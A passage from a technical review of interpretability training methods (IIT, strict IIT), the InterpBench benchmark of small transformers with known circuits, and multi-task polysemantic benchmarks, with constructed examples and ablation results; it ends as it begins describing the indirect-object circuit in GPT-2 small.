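The third task, MQNLI, is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, and assigned the variable to the vector above the first sentence's verb, trying six layers. From layer 6 onwards, IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. Data augmentation also gave excellent accuracy, but its IIA was very low. This is the clearest of the three results because the two networks gave practically the same answers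 but responded very differently to swaps.

### Checking the loss module by module

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) applies IIT to predicting blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm is a simplified version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted. It has 13 variables, such as the amount of glucose in the stomach. The network has one module for each variable, and the modules are connected in the same pattern as the variables. Because every module is aligned with a variable, this design leaves far less of the network outside the alignment than a standard transformer does.

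They trained on virtual patients, gave the swap loss three times the weight of the ordinary loss, and tested on 30 other virtual patients with 10 random seeds. The mean squared error fell from 301 to 256 for predictions 30 minutes ahead and from 981 to 885 for predictions 60 minutes ahead. Results varied widely between seeds, and they did not test for significance. When they used the original simulator as the algorithm, none of their four network designs improved on every measure at every prediction horizon.

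They also measured the loss after swaps for each module separately, which is more informative than a single total. The loss never reached zero. In the test results they list for one seed, the modules' average errors were between 1.1 and 2.4 mg/dL, which they consider a good degree of abstraction. At 30 minutes, the largest errors were in the two modules for glucose in plasma and tissue, whose equations are among the most complicated.

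Nine of the 12 listed modules had the same average at 30 minutes, 1.21, possibly because swapping them hardly changes the prediction in either the simulator or the network. If so, a low error is weak evidence of what the modules hold. The sentence experiment guarded against this by using 20 sources per base, half of them chosen to change the answer.

Esponera and Cinà add a warning about the algorithm itself. If it contains mistakes, IIT will train the network to reproduce them.

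### How a free component can affect the output

In a standard transformer, the alignment usually leaves many components without a matching variable in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, calls these components "forgotten". No swap in the algorithm corresponds to swapping a forgotten component, so the IIT loss has no term for these components.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem using an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Even if the network has perfect accuracy after IIT and the aligned node passes every swap test, the other two nodes may still affect the output.

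Here is a constructed illustration with specific values. The aligned node is a = 3x, the free nodes are b = x and c = −x, and the output is a + b + c + 2. For base 2 and source 5:

| What takes its value from the source | Network's output | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 8 | 8 |
| a | 15 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 17 | 17 |
| b | 6 + 5 − 2 + 2 = 11 | 8 |
| c | 6 + 2 − 5 + 2 = 5 | 8 |
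| b and c together | 6 + 5 − 5 + 2 = 8 | 8 |

Swapping *a* gives the right answer for every pair, so the IIA is 100%. The ordinary loss and the IIT loss are both zero, so gradient descent changes nothing. But swapping *b* or *c* alone changes the output whenever the base and source differ.

In this example, IIT forces the free nodes b and c to cancel, but it doesn't force either of them to be constant. Let r(x) be everything in the output other than a. After a swap, the output is 3x′ + r(x), which must equal 3x′ + 2 for every base x, so r(x) must always be 2.

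The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness would not detect this either. If a researcher replaces b and c with their averages over a dataset, the averages also cancel and the output is still 3x + 2. A researcher can detect these nodes by swapping them one at a time, which would not reveal a backup route.

If a benchmark's answer key contained only a, a method that correctly reported b and c would lose marks, even though b and c are arguably harmless because they cancel on every ordinary input.

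Free nodes may also carry out part of the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues point out that some of the computation an aligned node is supposed to contain may end up elsewhere.

### The test on 16 tasks

Gupta and colleagues then looked for such effects in trained transformers. They compiled 16 programs, including frac_prevs, with Tracr and used each compiled model as the algorithm for a new transformer to learn. The new transformers had up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled models usually had one or two, which left spare heads outside the circuit. They matched each head in the compiled model's circuit with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer. They trained the IIT models on an ordinary loss and an IIT loss, weighted equally, until IIA on validation data reached 100%.

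The aligned components passed every validation swap, which left open what the other components did. Gupta and colleagues swapped each component in turn and measured its node effect. For programs with numerical outputs, they counted an output as changed if it differed by 0.05 or more.

They also used a measure that picks up changes in the output probabilities even when the answer stays the same. Let D be the KL divergence between the network's output and the correct answer for the base. The normalised effect is

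$$\frac{D_{\text{swap}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{base}}}$$

where the subscripts refer to the output after the swap, the output on the base alone and the output on the source alone. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference to D, and 1 if the swap takes the output as far from the base's answer as running the whole network on the source would.

Gupta and colleagues plot node effects by type of model for seven randomly chosen tasks, and in all seven, nodes outside the circuit consistently had high effects in the IIT models. The KL measure gave similar results on five randomly chosen categorical tasks, where most IIT models had high values outside the circuit and the components inside and outside it were not clearly separated. A plot of all 16 tasks shows several components outside the circuit with much larger effects than they should have. Gupta and colleagues conclude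 that IIT transformers do not correctly implement the desired circuits.

The IIT results are plotted without a table of values, so it is hard to say how large the typical effect is or what share of the free components had one. The comparison is well controlled, however. In models with the same set-up plus a strictness loss, which penalizes changes caused by swapping free components, the components outside the circuit had low effects. The tasks evidently don't require the extra components.

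A high node effect doesn't show whether a component supplies part of the answer or is one of a pair whose effects cancel, like b and c. Either way, the compiled program's circuit omits some components that matter in the IIT model, even though the IIA is perfect.

This looseness may be one way IIT models resemble ordinary networks. In another test, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, an automated method that prunes connections with little effect on the output, on several kinds of model. They replaced the components it rejected with their averages and measured accuracy at different pruning thresholds. The correlation with the accuracies of ordinarily trained models, averaged over five tasks, was 0.86 for IIT, 0.80 for the strict version and 0.57 for Tracr. Gupta and colleagues suggest that IIT scores higher than the strict version because it leaves so many components unrestricted. The gap is small,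 however, as it was for the weight histograms.

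## InterpBench: strict training and what ablation tests show

IIT lets a network use components outside the alignment because training never swaps them. Gupta and colleagues therefore developed strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which also swaps these free components and penalises the network if its answer becomes wrong. They used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, each with a list of the components and connections in its circuit. In their tests, changing a single free component hardly ever changed a model's answer. But when they replaced all the free components at once with averages, 14 of the 16 models tested made errors, and it is still unclear why.

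### The strictness loss

For a free component F, SIIT adds the following loss:

$$J_{\mathrm{strict}}(\theta) = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_x,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{L}_\theta, x, x', F)\big)$$

Here $y_x$ is the correct answer for the base input x. The specified algorithm has no variable that corresponds to F, so swapping F should leave the answer at $y_x$.

In the earlier network for 3x + 2, the free nodes b = x and c = −x cancelled each other, so the IIT loss was zero. But if we run the network on base input 2 and replace b with its value on source input 5, the output is 11 instead of 8. With squared error, the strictness loss is 3² = 9. If b is βx and c is −βx, the same swap gives a loss of 9β², so gradient descent pushes β towards zero.

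The strictness loss doesn't require b itself to be zero. If b were 0.5 for every input and the network added 1.5 at the end instead of 2, each swap would replace 0.5 with 0.5 and the loss would be zero. The node could also keep varying, as long as the variation didn't affect the rest of the network. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that free components can still make constant contributions, and that a component that is constant on the task's inputs may not be constant on other inputs.

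In a later retrospective, Gupta and colleagues write that stopping gradients from flowing outside the circuit, or freezing the weights there, worked less well than the strictness loss. They suggest the residual streams may have been so small that components outside the circuit, which started from random weights, always added noise to the dimensions the circuit needed. The strictness loss greatly reduced the size of some of these components.

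Some of the models are tiny. The settings that Iván Arcuschin, one of InterpBench's creators, published in *Add new models* (as iarcuschin) include a model that doubles each number in a sequence. Its residual stream has four dimensions, each head has one, and the heads and MLPs have 384 weights in total. With so few dimensions, any component that writes to the stream is likely to interfere with the others.

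### From compiled program to trained model

InterpBench has 85 models based on RASP programs and one that completes sentences with the right name. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs from a few examples, and the other 59 come from an existing collection called TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models in detail, all based on GPT-4's programs. They number each task as a case, and frac_prevs is case 3.

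As in the IIT experiments, the specified algorithm is a compiled Tracr model, and the alignment matches its heads with randomly chosen heads in the same layer of the new transformer. It also matches each compiled MLP with the MLP in the same layer. The new heads have half as many dimensions as the compiled ones. The residual stream is as wide as all the heads in a layer combined, and each MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream.

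In frac_prevs, the first layer's MLP should therefore hold is_x, and one head in the second layer should hold frac_prevs. If the new model has four heads per layer, eight of its ten components are free.

The original algorithm takes a pair of inputs and updates the weights three times:

1. It picks a random variable, swaps it in both the algorithm and the network, and reduces the IIT loss.
2. It picks a random free component, swaps it, and reduces the strictness loss.
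3. It runs the network on the base input without a swap and reduces the ordinary loss.

Each update can partly undo the previous one. For the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues summed the three losses and made a single update, which they found more stable.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the weight of the strictness loss on four tasks, training for at most ten epochs (passes through the training data) and weighting the other two losses at 1. A weight of 0.5 gave the best results on average. Lower weights made the network more sensitive to its free components, while higher ones reduced its accuracy on swaps of aligned components. The 16 main models use weights from 0.4 to 1, except for case 3, which uses 10.

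Training continues until the network scores 100% on both IIA and strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), the share of swaps on free components that leave the output unchanged. Gupta and colleagues measure both on a validation set a fifth the size of the training set, which has 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

A score of 100% is less conclusive than it sounds because it comes from a sample of swaps. A researcher who later revised the code reports that the original version calculated IIA for only one component per validation batch, rather than all of them. Because training stops once both scores reach 100%, a lucky sample can end training too early.

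The threshold for later models was slightly lower, and training can stop at 99.9% in the settings that iarcuschin published. Among the 69 added models, the lowest final IIA was 99.900%, and the lowest SIIA was 99.623%, for a model that counts how often each token occurs.

### Changing one component at a time

Gupta and colleagues measured the node effect of every component in the 16 main models. In 12 of the models, the effect of every free component rounded to 0.00. In the other four, the largest effect of a free component was 0.01 in cases 8 and 18, 0.04 in case 21 and 0.09 in case 3. The aligned components usually had much larger effects. In 11 models, swapping any of them changed the output every time.

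The results were practically the same when Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation, and the largest effect of a free component was still 0.09. Mean ablation is a useful check because the models were not trained with averaged activations. KL divergence also separated the circuit from the free components in the five tasks for which they plotted it.

Compared with IIT, which left free components influential, SIIT training evidently has its intended effect. But these tests only establish that the model rarely depends on any one component outside the circuit, which is weaker than the claim in Gupta and colleagues' retrospective that the model "genuinely doesn't use" those components.

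A perfect SIIA doesn't rule out a small effect from a free component. In Case 3, a free component changes 9% of outputs in the test data, although the model had to reach 100% SIIA on the validation data. For numerical tasks, the node effect doesn't count output shifts below the 0.05 threshold.

### Zeroing one component at a time

Under zero ablation, the circuit and the free components are harder to tell apart. In case 4, which subtracts the share of closing tokens so far from the share of opening ones, the median effect of a free component was 0.750. The largest was 1.000, which exceeded the largest effect of any aligned component in the circuit, 0.978.

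Case 4 is the most extreme example, but seven other models also had at least one free component with a measurable effect. The largest effect was 0.428 in case 3 and between 0.013 and 0.113 in the other six. In the remaining eight models, zeroing a single free component never changed the output.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". They also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Case 20, which detects spam, supports this. Swapping an aligned component always changed the output but zeroing one never did, so someone who used only zero ablation would conclude that the circuit does nothing.

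In case 4, neither swapping nor averaging one of the free components had a measurable effect. Constant contributions could explain the results for this case, because only zeroing disturbs them.

The evidence from the activations is more mixed. Gupta and colleagues measured the average size of each component's output and how much it varied. They also read each component's output as if it were the model's final output, and checked how well it correlated with the real one. Many components did correlate with it, but most free components with a large zero-ablation effect had small outputs that varied little. Their example is a head in the last layer of case 3 whose output has an average length of 1.51 ± 0.55. That variation is more than a third of the average, so the output is hardly constant, though it could vary between positions and not between inputs. The last MLP in case 11 has similar figures,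 and Gupta and colleagues say they don't understand its role very well.

How much zero ablation matters also depends on the definition of implementation. In their retrospective, Gupta and colleagues compare IIT with a stricter notion of abstraction from Beckers and Halpern, which also covers interventions on components outside the alignment. They argue that the strictness loss supplies the missing condition. But the original strictness loss only covers interventions on one component at a time, using values that occur on real inputs, and the stricter definition has neither limit. By that definition, case 4 fails even if its free components are perfectly constant. That seems too demanding for a benchmark, because a constant carries no information about the input. Still, a discovery method that uses zero ablation will probably report those components and get a lower score for it.

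### Averaging all the free components together

Gupta and colleagues also ablated every free component at once and measured how often the remaining circuit gave the right answer. For half of the main models, the table compares these results with the largest effect of any single free component.

| Case | Task | Largest effect, swapped alone | Largest effect, zeroed alone | Accuracy, all averaged | Accuracy, all zeroed |
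|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Share of "x" so far | 0.09 | 0.428 | 0.0 | 0.131 |
| 4 | Share of opening minus closing tokens | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.248 |
| 8 | Return the input | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| 20 | Detect spam | 0.00 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| 21 | Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.107 | 0.889 | 0.544 |
| 29 | Abbreviate each token | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| 36 | Classify tokens by emoji | 0.00 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
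| 37 | Reverse each word, with exceptions | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.837 | 0.548 |

Only cases 20 and 36 kept perfect accuracy under mean ablation. Case 29 is perhaps the most puzzling, because none of its free components had a measurable effect when swapped, mean-ablated or zeroed alone, but mean-ablating them all at once made about a quarter of the answers wrong.

Constant contributions can't explain these losses as easily as they explain the zero-ablation results. The average of a constant is the same constant, so replacing any number of constant components with their averages should not change the network's output.

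There is one way around this, which depends on how one calculates the average. Suppose each of eight free components adds 0.04 to the output at the first position and subtracts 0.04 at the second, whatever the input. The aligned head could compensate by being 0.32 too low at the first position and 0.32 too high at the second. Every answer would be correct, and so would every answer after a swap, because a swap takes each position's value from the same position in another run. The tests would then give the following results:

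| Ablation | Change in the output | Counts as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one free component | 0 | No |
| Average one, over both positions | 0.04 | No |
| Average all eight, over both positions | 0.32 | Yes |
| Average all eight, separately for each position | 0 | No |

The error in this example comes from averaging the two positions together, not from the circuit. The same error may have occurred in the real tests. Gupta and colleagues define the replacement only as a component's mean activation in the dataset and don't specify whether they calculated it separately for each position. If they did, at least some of the free components must vary with the input, and removing that variation from all of them at once must affect the output. If they didn't, some of the losses may be unrelated to which components carry out the algorithm.

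IIT itself also prevents the free components that work alongside or after the aligned head in case 3 from jointly contributing much that depends on the input, as in the 3x + 2 network. But components in earlier layers can still pass information to the aligned ones, and two early heads that pass on the same token could back each other up.

One of Gupta and colleagues' two other explanations is that ablating many components at once can easily push the activations outside their usual range, as it can in ordinary networks. That's plausible, but it requires the components to vary, at least between positions. If they were constant at each position and the averages were position-specific, the ablation would not push anything out of range. Mean ablation also isn't always a harsh test. For another circuit, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that replacing edge activations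 with averages gave much higher faithfulness than resampling them from other prompts.

Their other explanation is that numerical tasks are more sensitive. An output that moves by 0.05 counts as wrong, whereas a classification changes only if another class scores higher than the correct one. This helps explain cases 3 and 4, the only numerical tasks among the 16. It doesn't explain case 8, where accuracy falls to 0.632 on a task that only requires the model to return its input, or case 26, where it falls to 0.641. The median accuracy of the 14 classification models was about 0.90.

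Gupta and colleagues also tried more lenient thresholds for case 3. With all its free components averaged, the model was right 28.9% of the time at a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5. These figures do little to show that the circuit works alone, because the correct answer is a fraction between 0 and 1. An error of 0.25 is a quarter of that range, and a program that always answered 0.5 would score 100% at a tolerance of 0.5.

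They don't show that it has stopped computing the fraction, either. Adding 0.2 to every correct answer would also give 0% accuracy at a tolerance of 0.05, though the circuit would have lost only a constant. A test from Li and Janson (2024), *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, could help. It replaces a component with the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss. If suitable constants at each position restored the accuracy of case 3, its free components would be supplying nothing that depends on the input. If no constants did, some of the computation would have to be outside the circuit.

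Another option would be to swap all the free components at once, so that they take values from a single real input. Checking every group of components soon becomes impractical, because eight free components can form 255 groups and each additional component roughly doubles the number. For the 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues swapped random groups during training, but they list results only for accuracy, IIA and SIIA, not for joint ablation.

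Gupta and colleagues also mention this exponential growth in the retrospective. Gupta concludes there that the project wasn't very useful, because the method doesn't scale and took far too long to get working even on Tracr programs.

### What happens inside a head

SIIT treats each attention head as a unit. A swap replaces the head's whole output, so training does not directly constrain how the head produces it. Gupta and colleagues note that a head can do its work through its queries and keys (which determine where it attends), its values (which determine what it copies), or both.

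For example, suppose a head has to compute whether an "x" has appeared so far. It could attend equally to all tokens up to the current one, copying 1 from each "x" and 0 from everything else, so that any result above zero means yes. Or it could attend to the "x" tokens if there are any and to the start token if there aren't, copying 1 from every ordinary token and 0 from the start token. The information about which tokens are "x" is in the values in the first design and in the attention pattern in the second.

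If a later MLP treats every positive number as yes, both designs pass all the swaps. This matters because Gupta and colleagues tested discovery methods that look for queries, keys and values separately. When comparing the results with the answer key, they counted a whole head as found if a method found any of these parts. A method can therefore get full credit for a head while being wrong about how the head works. For the same reason, InterpBench can't be used to check claims about the inside of a head.

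### Circuits with idle parts and very simple tasks

The circuit can also include a component that does nothing. In case 8, the aligned components' effects range from 0.00 to 1.00, with quartiles of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. These values fit a circuit of two components, one that always changes the output and one that never does. Mean ablation also gives a minimum effect of 0.00.

The compiled program is probably the cause. The model has an IIA of 100%, so its output after a swap matches the algorithm's. If swapping the component never changes the model's output, swapping the corresponding variable can't change the algorithm's output either, at least on the pairs tested. SIIT appears to have correctly copied an idle part of the specification. A discovery method that leaves the component out describes the network correctly but gets a lower score.

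A more general problem is that many of the tasks are very simple. In Case 33, for example, the model has to label each token as having an odd or even number of characters. It can't count the characters because it receives each token as a single unit, so it must learn the answer for each token in its vocabulary. An MLP can store these answers as a lookup table, so the task doesn't need an attention head. In eight of the 16 main models, including the one for Case 33, the aligned components all have the same effect, which suggests that the circuit has only one component.

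The researcher who revised the training code also reviewed the tasks and judged that some were pure memorisation and others didn't work as intended. The researcher considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust. Case 18 classifies tokens by how often they occur and case 19 removes consecutive duplicates, so both have to combine information from several positions. But these five cases include the two models with the lowest accuracy under joint mean ablation, and the results look less reassuring for the circuits that remain when the simple tasks are set aside.

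Many of the later tasks are just as simple. More than half of the 69 apply a fixed function, such as a square root or a sine, to each token separately. Two others largely repeat main tasks: case 19 appears again, and case 39 is frac_prevs with longer sequences. Seven of the ten models that iarcuschin uploaded together have identical circuit label files. They compute the arcsine, the absolute value, the Fibonacci number, the sine, the nearest integer, and two kinds of rounding to a multiple of 3. Discovering the circuit is practically the same problem in all seven, so they add much less evidence than seven different circuits would.

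The results also apply only to inputs like those in training. If a task has sequences of ten tokens chosen evenly from four, a sequence of all "x" comes up about once in a million draws, so even the largest training set would probably not contain it. Training would then not penalize the free components for affecting the answer on that sequence. Discovery methods that use unusual inputs, or add noise to a model's activations, may therefore find effects that SIIT did not remove.

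## Backup routes and models trained to carry several circuits

The original strictness loss swaps one free component at a time. In 2024, Anders and Garriga-Alonso, building on InterpBench, suspected that this left room for backup routes, which affect the output only when another component is disturbed. They changed the training to swap random groups of free components, and used the new version to train transformers that each carry out several algorithms. Gupta and colleagues then adopted the change for 69 more InterpBench models. Neither team tested directly whether the original training had produced backup routes, or whether the new training removes them.

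### How a backup route could survive

Anders and Garriga-Alonso are referring to the arrangement described earlier, where two spare heads duplicate the aligned head's work and an MLP discards whichever copy differs from the other two. Each strictness update leaves one of the spare heads intact, so the network could use both and still pass every test on them.

The IIT loss rules out the simplest kind of backup route, in which the MLP takes a majority vote of the aligned head and two spare heads. When training swaps the aligned head, the spare heads still hold the base input's value and form the majority, so the output stays the same when the algorithm requires it to change. A backup route can survive training only if the aligned head determines the output whenever it is the only component swapped.

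The following network, a constructed example and not one that anybody has found in a trained model, meets that condition. The specification is y = x₁ + x₂, and the network's output is

$$a_1 + a_2 + (a_1 - u_1)(a_2 - u_2)$$

The aligned components a₁ and a₂ carry x₁ and x₂. The free components u₁ and u₂ carry second copies of the same two numbers, so on an ordinary input both brackets are zero. For base (1, 2) and source (4, 7):

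| What takes its value from the source | Network's output | Required output | Does the original training test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 0 × 0 = 3 | 3 | Yes |
| a₁ | 4 + 2 + 3 × 0 = 6 | 6 | Yes |
| a₂ | 1 + 7 + 0 × 5 = 8 | 8 | Yes |
| u₁ | 1 + 2 + (−3) × 0 = 3 | 3 | Yes |
| u₂ | 1 + 2 + 0 × (−5) = 3 | 3 | Yes |
| u₁ and u₂ | 1 + 2 + (−3) × (−5) = 18 | 3 | No |
| a₁ and u₂ | 4 + 2 + 3 × (−5) = −9 | 6 | No |
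| a₁ and a₂ | 4 + 7 + 3 × 5 = 26 | 11 | No |

A single swap makes only one bracket nonzero, so the product of the two brackets is still zero. This is true for every pair of inputs, so the ordinary, IIT and strictness losses are all zero, and both IIA and SIIA are 100%. Mean-ablating u₁ or u₂ alone also has no effect, but mean-ablating both does. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, the averages are 4.5 and the network adds (1 − 4.5)(2 − 4.5) = 8.75 to the correct answer. Several of the main InterpBench models show the same pattern, though it could have other explanations.

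The example shows that the original training would leave such a route in place if it arose. It gives no reason to expect gradient descent to build one, since the extra term doesn't improve any answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso expect backup routes because the ordinary loss rewards the network for using every component that helps, including the free ones. That is plausible, and backup heads do occur in GPT-2 small, but it is still a conjecture. They don't report finding a backup route in a trained model, or comparing models trained with single swaps to models trained with group swaps.

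### Swapping random groups

Their remedy is to decide separately for each free component, with a probability of 50%, whether to swap it in a given strictness update. All the chosen components then take their values from the same source input. With two free components, there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Free components swapped | Original training | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 25% |
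| u₁ only | 50% | 25% |
| u₂ only | 50% | 25% |
| Both | 0% | 25% |

A quarter of the updates therefore test the pair that the original training never tested, and the chance of missing it in 20 updates in a row is about 0.3%. If the extra term has strength β, the output after the joint swap is 3 + 15β, and its squared error is 225β². The average over the four outcomes is about 56β², so gradient descent now tends to reduce β.

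In a model with eight free components, any given pair is still swapped together in a quarter of the updates, usually along with some of the others. Larger sets of backups are harder to detect. If eight heads hold copies of a value and any one intact copy preserves the output, only an update that swaps all eight will reveal them, which happens once in 256 updates on average.

The remedy also has a gap, because no update swaps a free component together with an aligned one. Suppose the last bracket in the example compares a₂ with x₂ instead of u₂. The final layer can read x₂ from the input's own entry in the residual stream, which training never swaps because it isn't the output of a head or an MLP. The only free component left is u₁, and swapping it alone doesn't change the output. All the losses are zero, even with random groups. But if u₁ and a₂ both take their values from the source, the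 network returns 1 + 7 + (−3) × 5 = −7, when the algorithm requires 8. Averaging every free component wouldn't reveal this route either.

### One loss instead of three

Anders and Garriga-Alonso made other changes to the training, mostly to get it to converge. Gupta and colleagues had tried replacing the original algorithm's three updates per batch with one update on the summed loss. The single update worked less well, and Anders got the same result with the standard optimiser settings. Anders and Garriga-Alonso found this troubling because it suggested that the network was moving towards the minimum of each loss in turn instead of settling into a minimum of their sum.

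They suspected the optimiser, Adam, which scales each weight's updates using a running average of its past squared gradients:

$$v_t = \beta_2\, v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient, and a larger $v_t$ means a smaller step. At the standard setting, β₂ = 0.999, a gradient's contribution to the average still has about 90% of its original size after 100 updates, while at β₂ = 0.9 almost none of it remains. They thought Adam's memory did less harm when each loss had a pause between its own updates, as in the three-step version. Lowering β₂ to 0.9 made the single update converge. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, since a shorter memory could help for other reasons.

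The loss they minimise is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}$$

Most of the original models used a weight of 1 for the ordinary loss. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reduced it because, although the ordinary and strictness losses both reward correct answers, the ordinary loss encourages the network to use all its components and the strictness loss penalises it for depending on the free ones. They gave the IIT loss the most weight because matching the algorithm is the hardest part. They also lowered the learning rate steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002 during training.

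The original algorithm was unstable. Gupta and colleagues trained models on seven tasks with ten random seeds each, and after 20 epochs the standard deviation averaged about 8 percentage points for SIIA and 9 for IIA, although it was close to zero on some tasks.

### The 69 later InterpBench models

For the 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues used a version of the training that they credit to Anders and Garriga-Alonso, with the summed loss, the shorter optimiser memory and the random groups. The strictness weight is 0.4 in one batch of models that iarcuschin uploaded and 0.7 in another of iarcuschin's models, which also has a different seed. Gupta and colleagues mention trying other combinations of weights and training for up to 3,000 epochs.

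All of these models finished with an IIA and SIIA of at least 99.9%, except the token-counting model mentioned earlier, whose SIIA was 99.623%.

How strongly these scores count against backup routes depends on how the team measured SIIA. If they swapped random groups of components, as in training, the scores are good evidence against routes like the one in the example. The example network would fail whenever a swap included both u₁ and u₂ and the source differed from the base in both numbers, which happens about 20% of the time for random digits. If they swapped one component at a time, the same network would score 100%. Their definition of SIIA fits both procedures.

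The team published no ablation tests for the 69 models. Case 19, which removes consecutive duplicates, is among both the 16 main models and the later ones. The older model was right 82.9% of the time when all its free components were averaged, and 52.7% when they were all zeroed. An easy start would be to run the newer model through the same two tests, which would show whether it depends less on its free components as a group. An improvement couldn't be credited to the random groups alone, because the optimiser settings and learning rate changed too. Isolating the effect of the random groups would require training pairs of models that differ only in how they sample the swaps, and then swapping the free components in combination. With eight free components, there are only 28 pairs to check.

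### Several algorithms in one transformer

Each InterpBench model performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues considered the models too small and simple for a useful test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, or feature, corresponds to one meaningful property of the input. SAEs are meant to help with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

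Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted models with known circuits in which polysemantic neurons might arise through ordinary gradient descent. They wrote four algorithms by hand and trained each into a transformer of its own, to check that it was feasible:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Are the parentheses so far balanced? | "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not |
| Are there more left than right parentheses? | "(()" has more left ones |
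| Blank out consecutive duplicates | "a a b c c a" becomes "a _ b c _ a" |
| Blank out every token that has appeared before | "a a b c c a b c" becomes "a _ b c _ _ _ _" |

The first algorithm keeps a running total, adding 1 for each "(" and subtracting 1 for each ")". A string is balanced if the total ends at zero (the elevation test) and never falls below zero (the horizon test). The results of these tests are the algorithm's two intermediate variables. The string "())(" has running totals of 1, 0, −1 and 0, so it passes the elevation test but fails the horizon test. If the base is "(())" and the source is "())(", replacing the base's horizon result with the source's should change the answer. Replacing the elevation result should not, because both strings pass that test.

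Random strings would be poor training data for this. Almost all of them are unbalanced, so a network could be right about 99% of the time by always answering "unbalanced". Most would also fail both tests, so swapping the result of one test would seldom change the correct answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a dataset in which a quarter of the strings fail only the elevation test and another quarter fail only the horizon test.

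To combine tasks, they put a number at the start of each input to identify the task, and assigned a spare attention head to read it. The combined algorithm runs every task's algorithm on the input and returns the answer for the task identified by the number. Each task keeps its own attention heads, but several tasks' variables can share an MLP, and a swap on that MLP replaces all of them together.

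This has a drawback for a project about polysemantic neurons. Suppose one MLP has to hold the horizon result for the first task and a duplicate flag for the third. The network could use half the neurons for each. Since every swap replaces the MLP's whole output, this arrangement would pass as easily as one where each neuron served both tasks. Anders and Garriga-Alonso deliberately did not force the variables onto the same neurons, because they wanted any overlap to arise naturally. They also note that superposition would require either many more tasks or a smaller residual stream.

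Swaps between tasks caused a different problem, because they could make the correct output depend on chance. If the base comes from a letter task and the source from a parenthesis task, swapping the task number makes the algorithm treat letters as parentheses. The tokens "a" and "b" have the same numerical codes as "(" and ")", but "c" has no counterpart, so the algorithm replaces it with a random parenthesis. The input "a c" then becomes either "((", which isn't balanced, or "()", which is. The network has no access to the random choice, so it can't be right more than half the time on average. A low IIA in a model that combines the two kinds of task could therefore come from the specification rather than the network. Combining only tasks with the same vocabulary would have avoided this but limited the choice of tasks. Swapping only within a task would have given the head that reads the task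 number no training signal from swaps.

Combining tasks may also make backup routes possible again. A head that belongs only to the third task's circuit is free for the first task, but it counts as aligned in the combined algorithm, so the random groups never include it. If IIT training still swaps one variable at a time, as in the original algorithm, two such heads could back each other up on inputs from the first task without increasing any loss.

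Anders published the models in August 2024 as *polysemantic-benchmarks* (evanhanders, 2024). He and Garriga-Alonso report accuracies on 2,000 sequences per circuit from the validation set, which also determined whether training could stop early, so the accuracies aren't an independent check. They ran out of time to look for polysemantic neurons or do the SAE experiments the models were meant for. They also leave to others the question of how to show that the free components contribute nothing meaningful.

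### When a method fails to find the planted variable

Anders and Garriga-Alonso note that if an SAE trained on one of these models has no feature for the horizon result, the SAE may have missed it, or the training may have failed to plant the variable as intended. Any later SAE experiment would need to tell these two cases apart, and they leave open how to do so.

Researchers could partly answer this by searching the MLP's output without the SAE for a direction along which a swap changes only the horizon result, as in the earlier example where p lay along a direction in the plane of two neurons. If they found one that also worked on inputs not used in the search, the variable would be there and the SAE would have missed it. If they found none, they would have learned little, because their own search could have missed it too.

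The SAE and the training could also both have worked. The running total in the parenthesis task is a number, and a network could store it along one direction or use a separate direction for each value. Either encoding can satisfy training on whole-MLP swaps. An SAE might then find a dozen features, each active for one value of the total, where the benchmark's designer expected a single feature. When Lindner and colleagues compressed their sorting model, the encoding similarly changed, and a variable that the compiler had spread over several dimensions ended up along one. Because the training doesn't determine the encoding, a designer would have to find out which one each network uses before scoring an SAE on these models.

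## The indirect-object circuit, found in GPT-2 and trained into a small transformer

All but one of the InterpBench models follow short RASP programs. The exception follows an algorithm that researchers believe GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). This case is useful because researchers can run the same test on GPT-2 small and on the network trained to imitate it.

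### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, propose that GPT-2 small completes the sentence in three steps:

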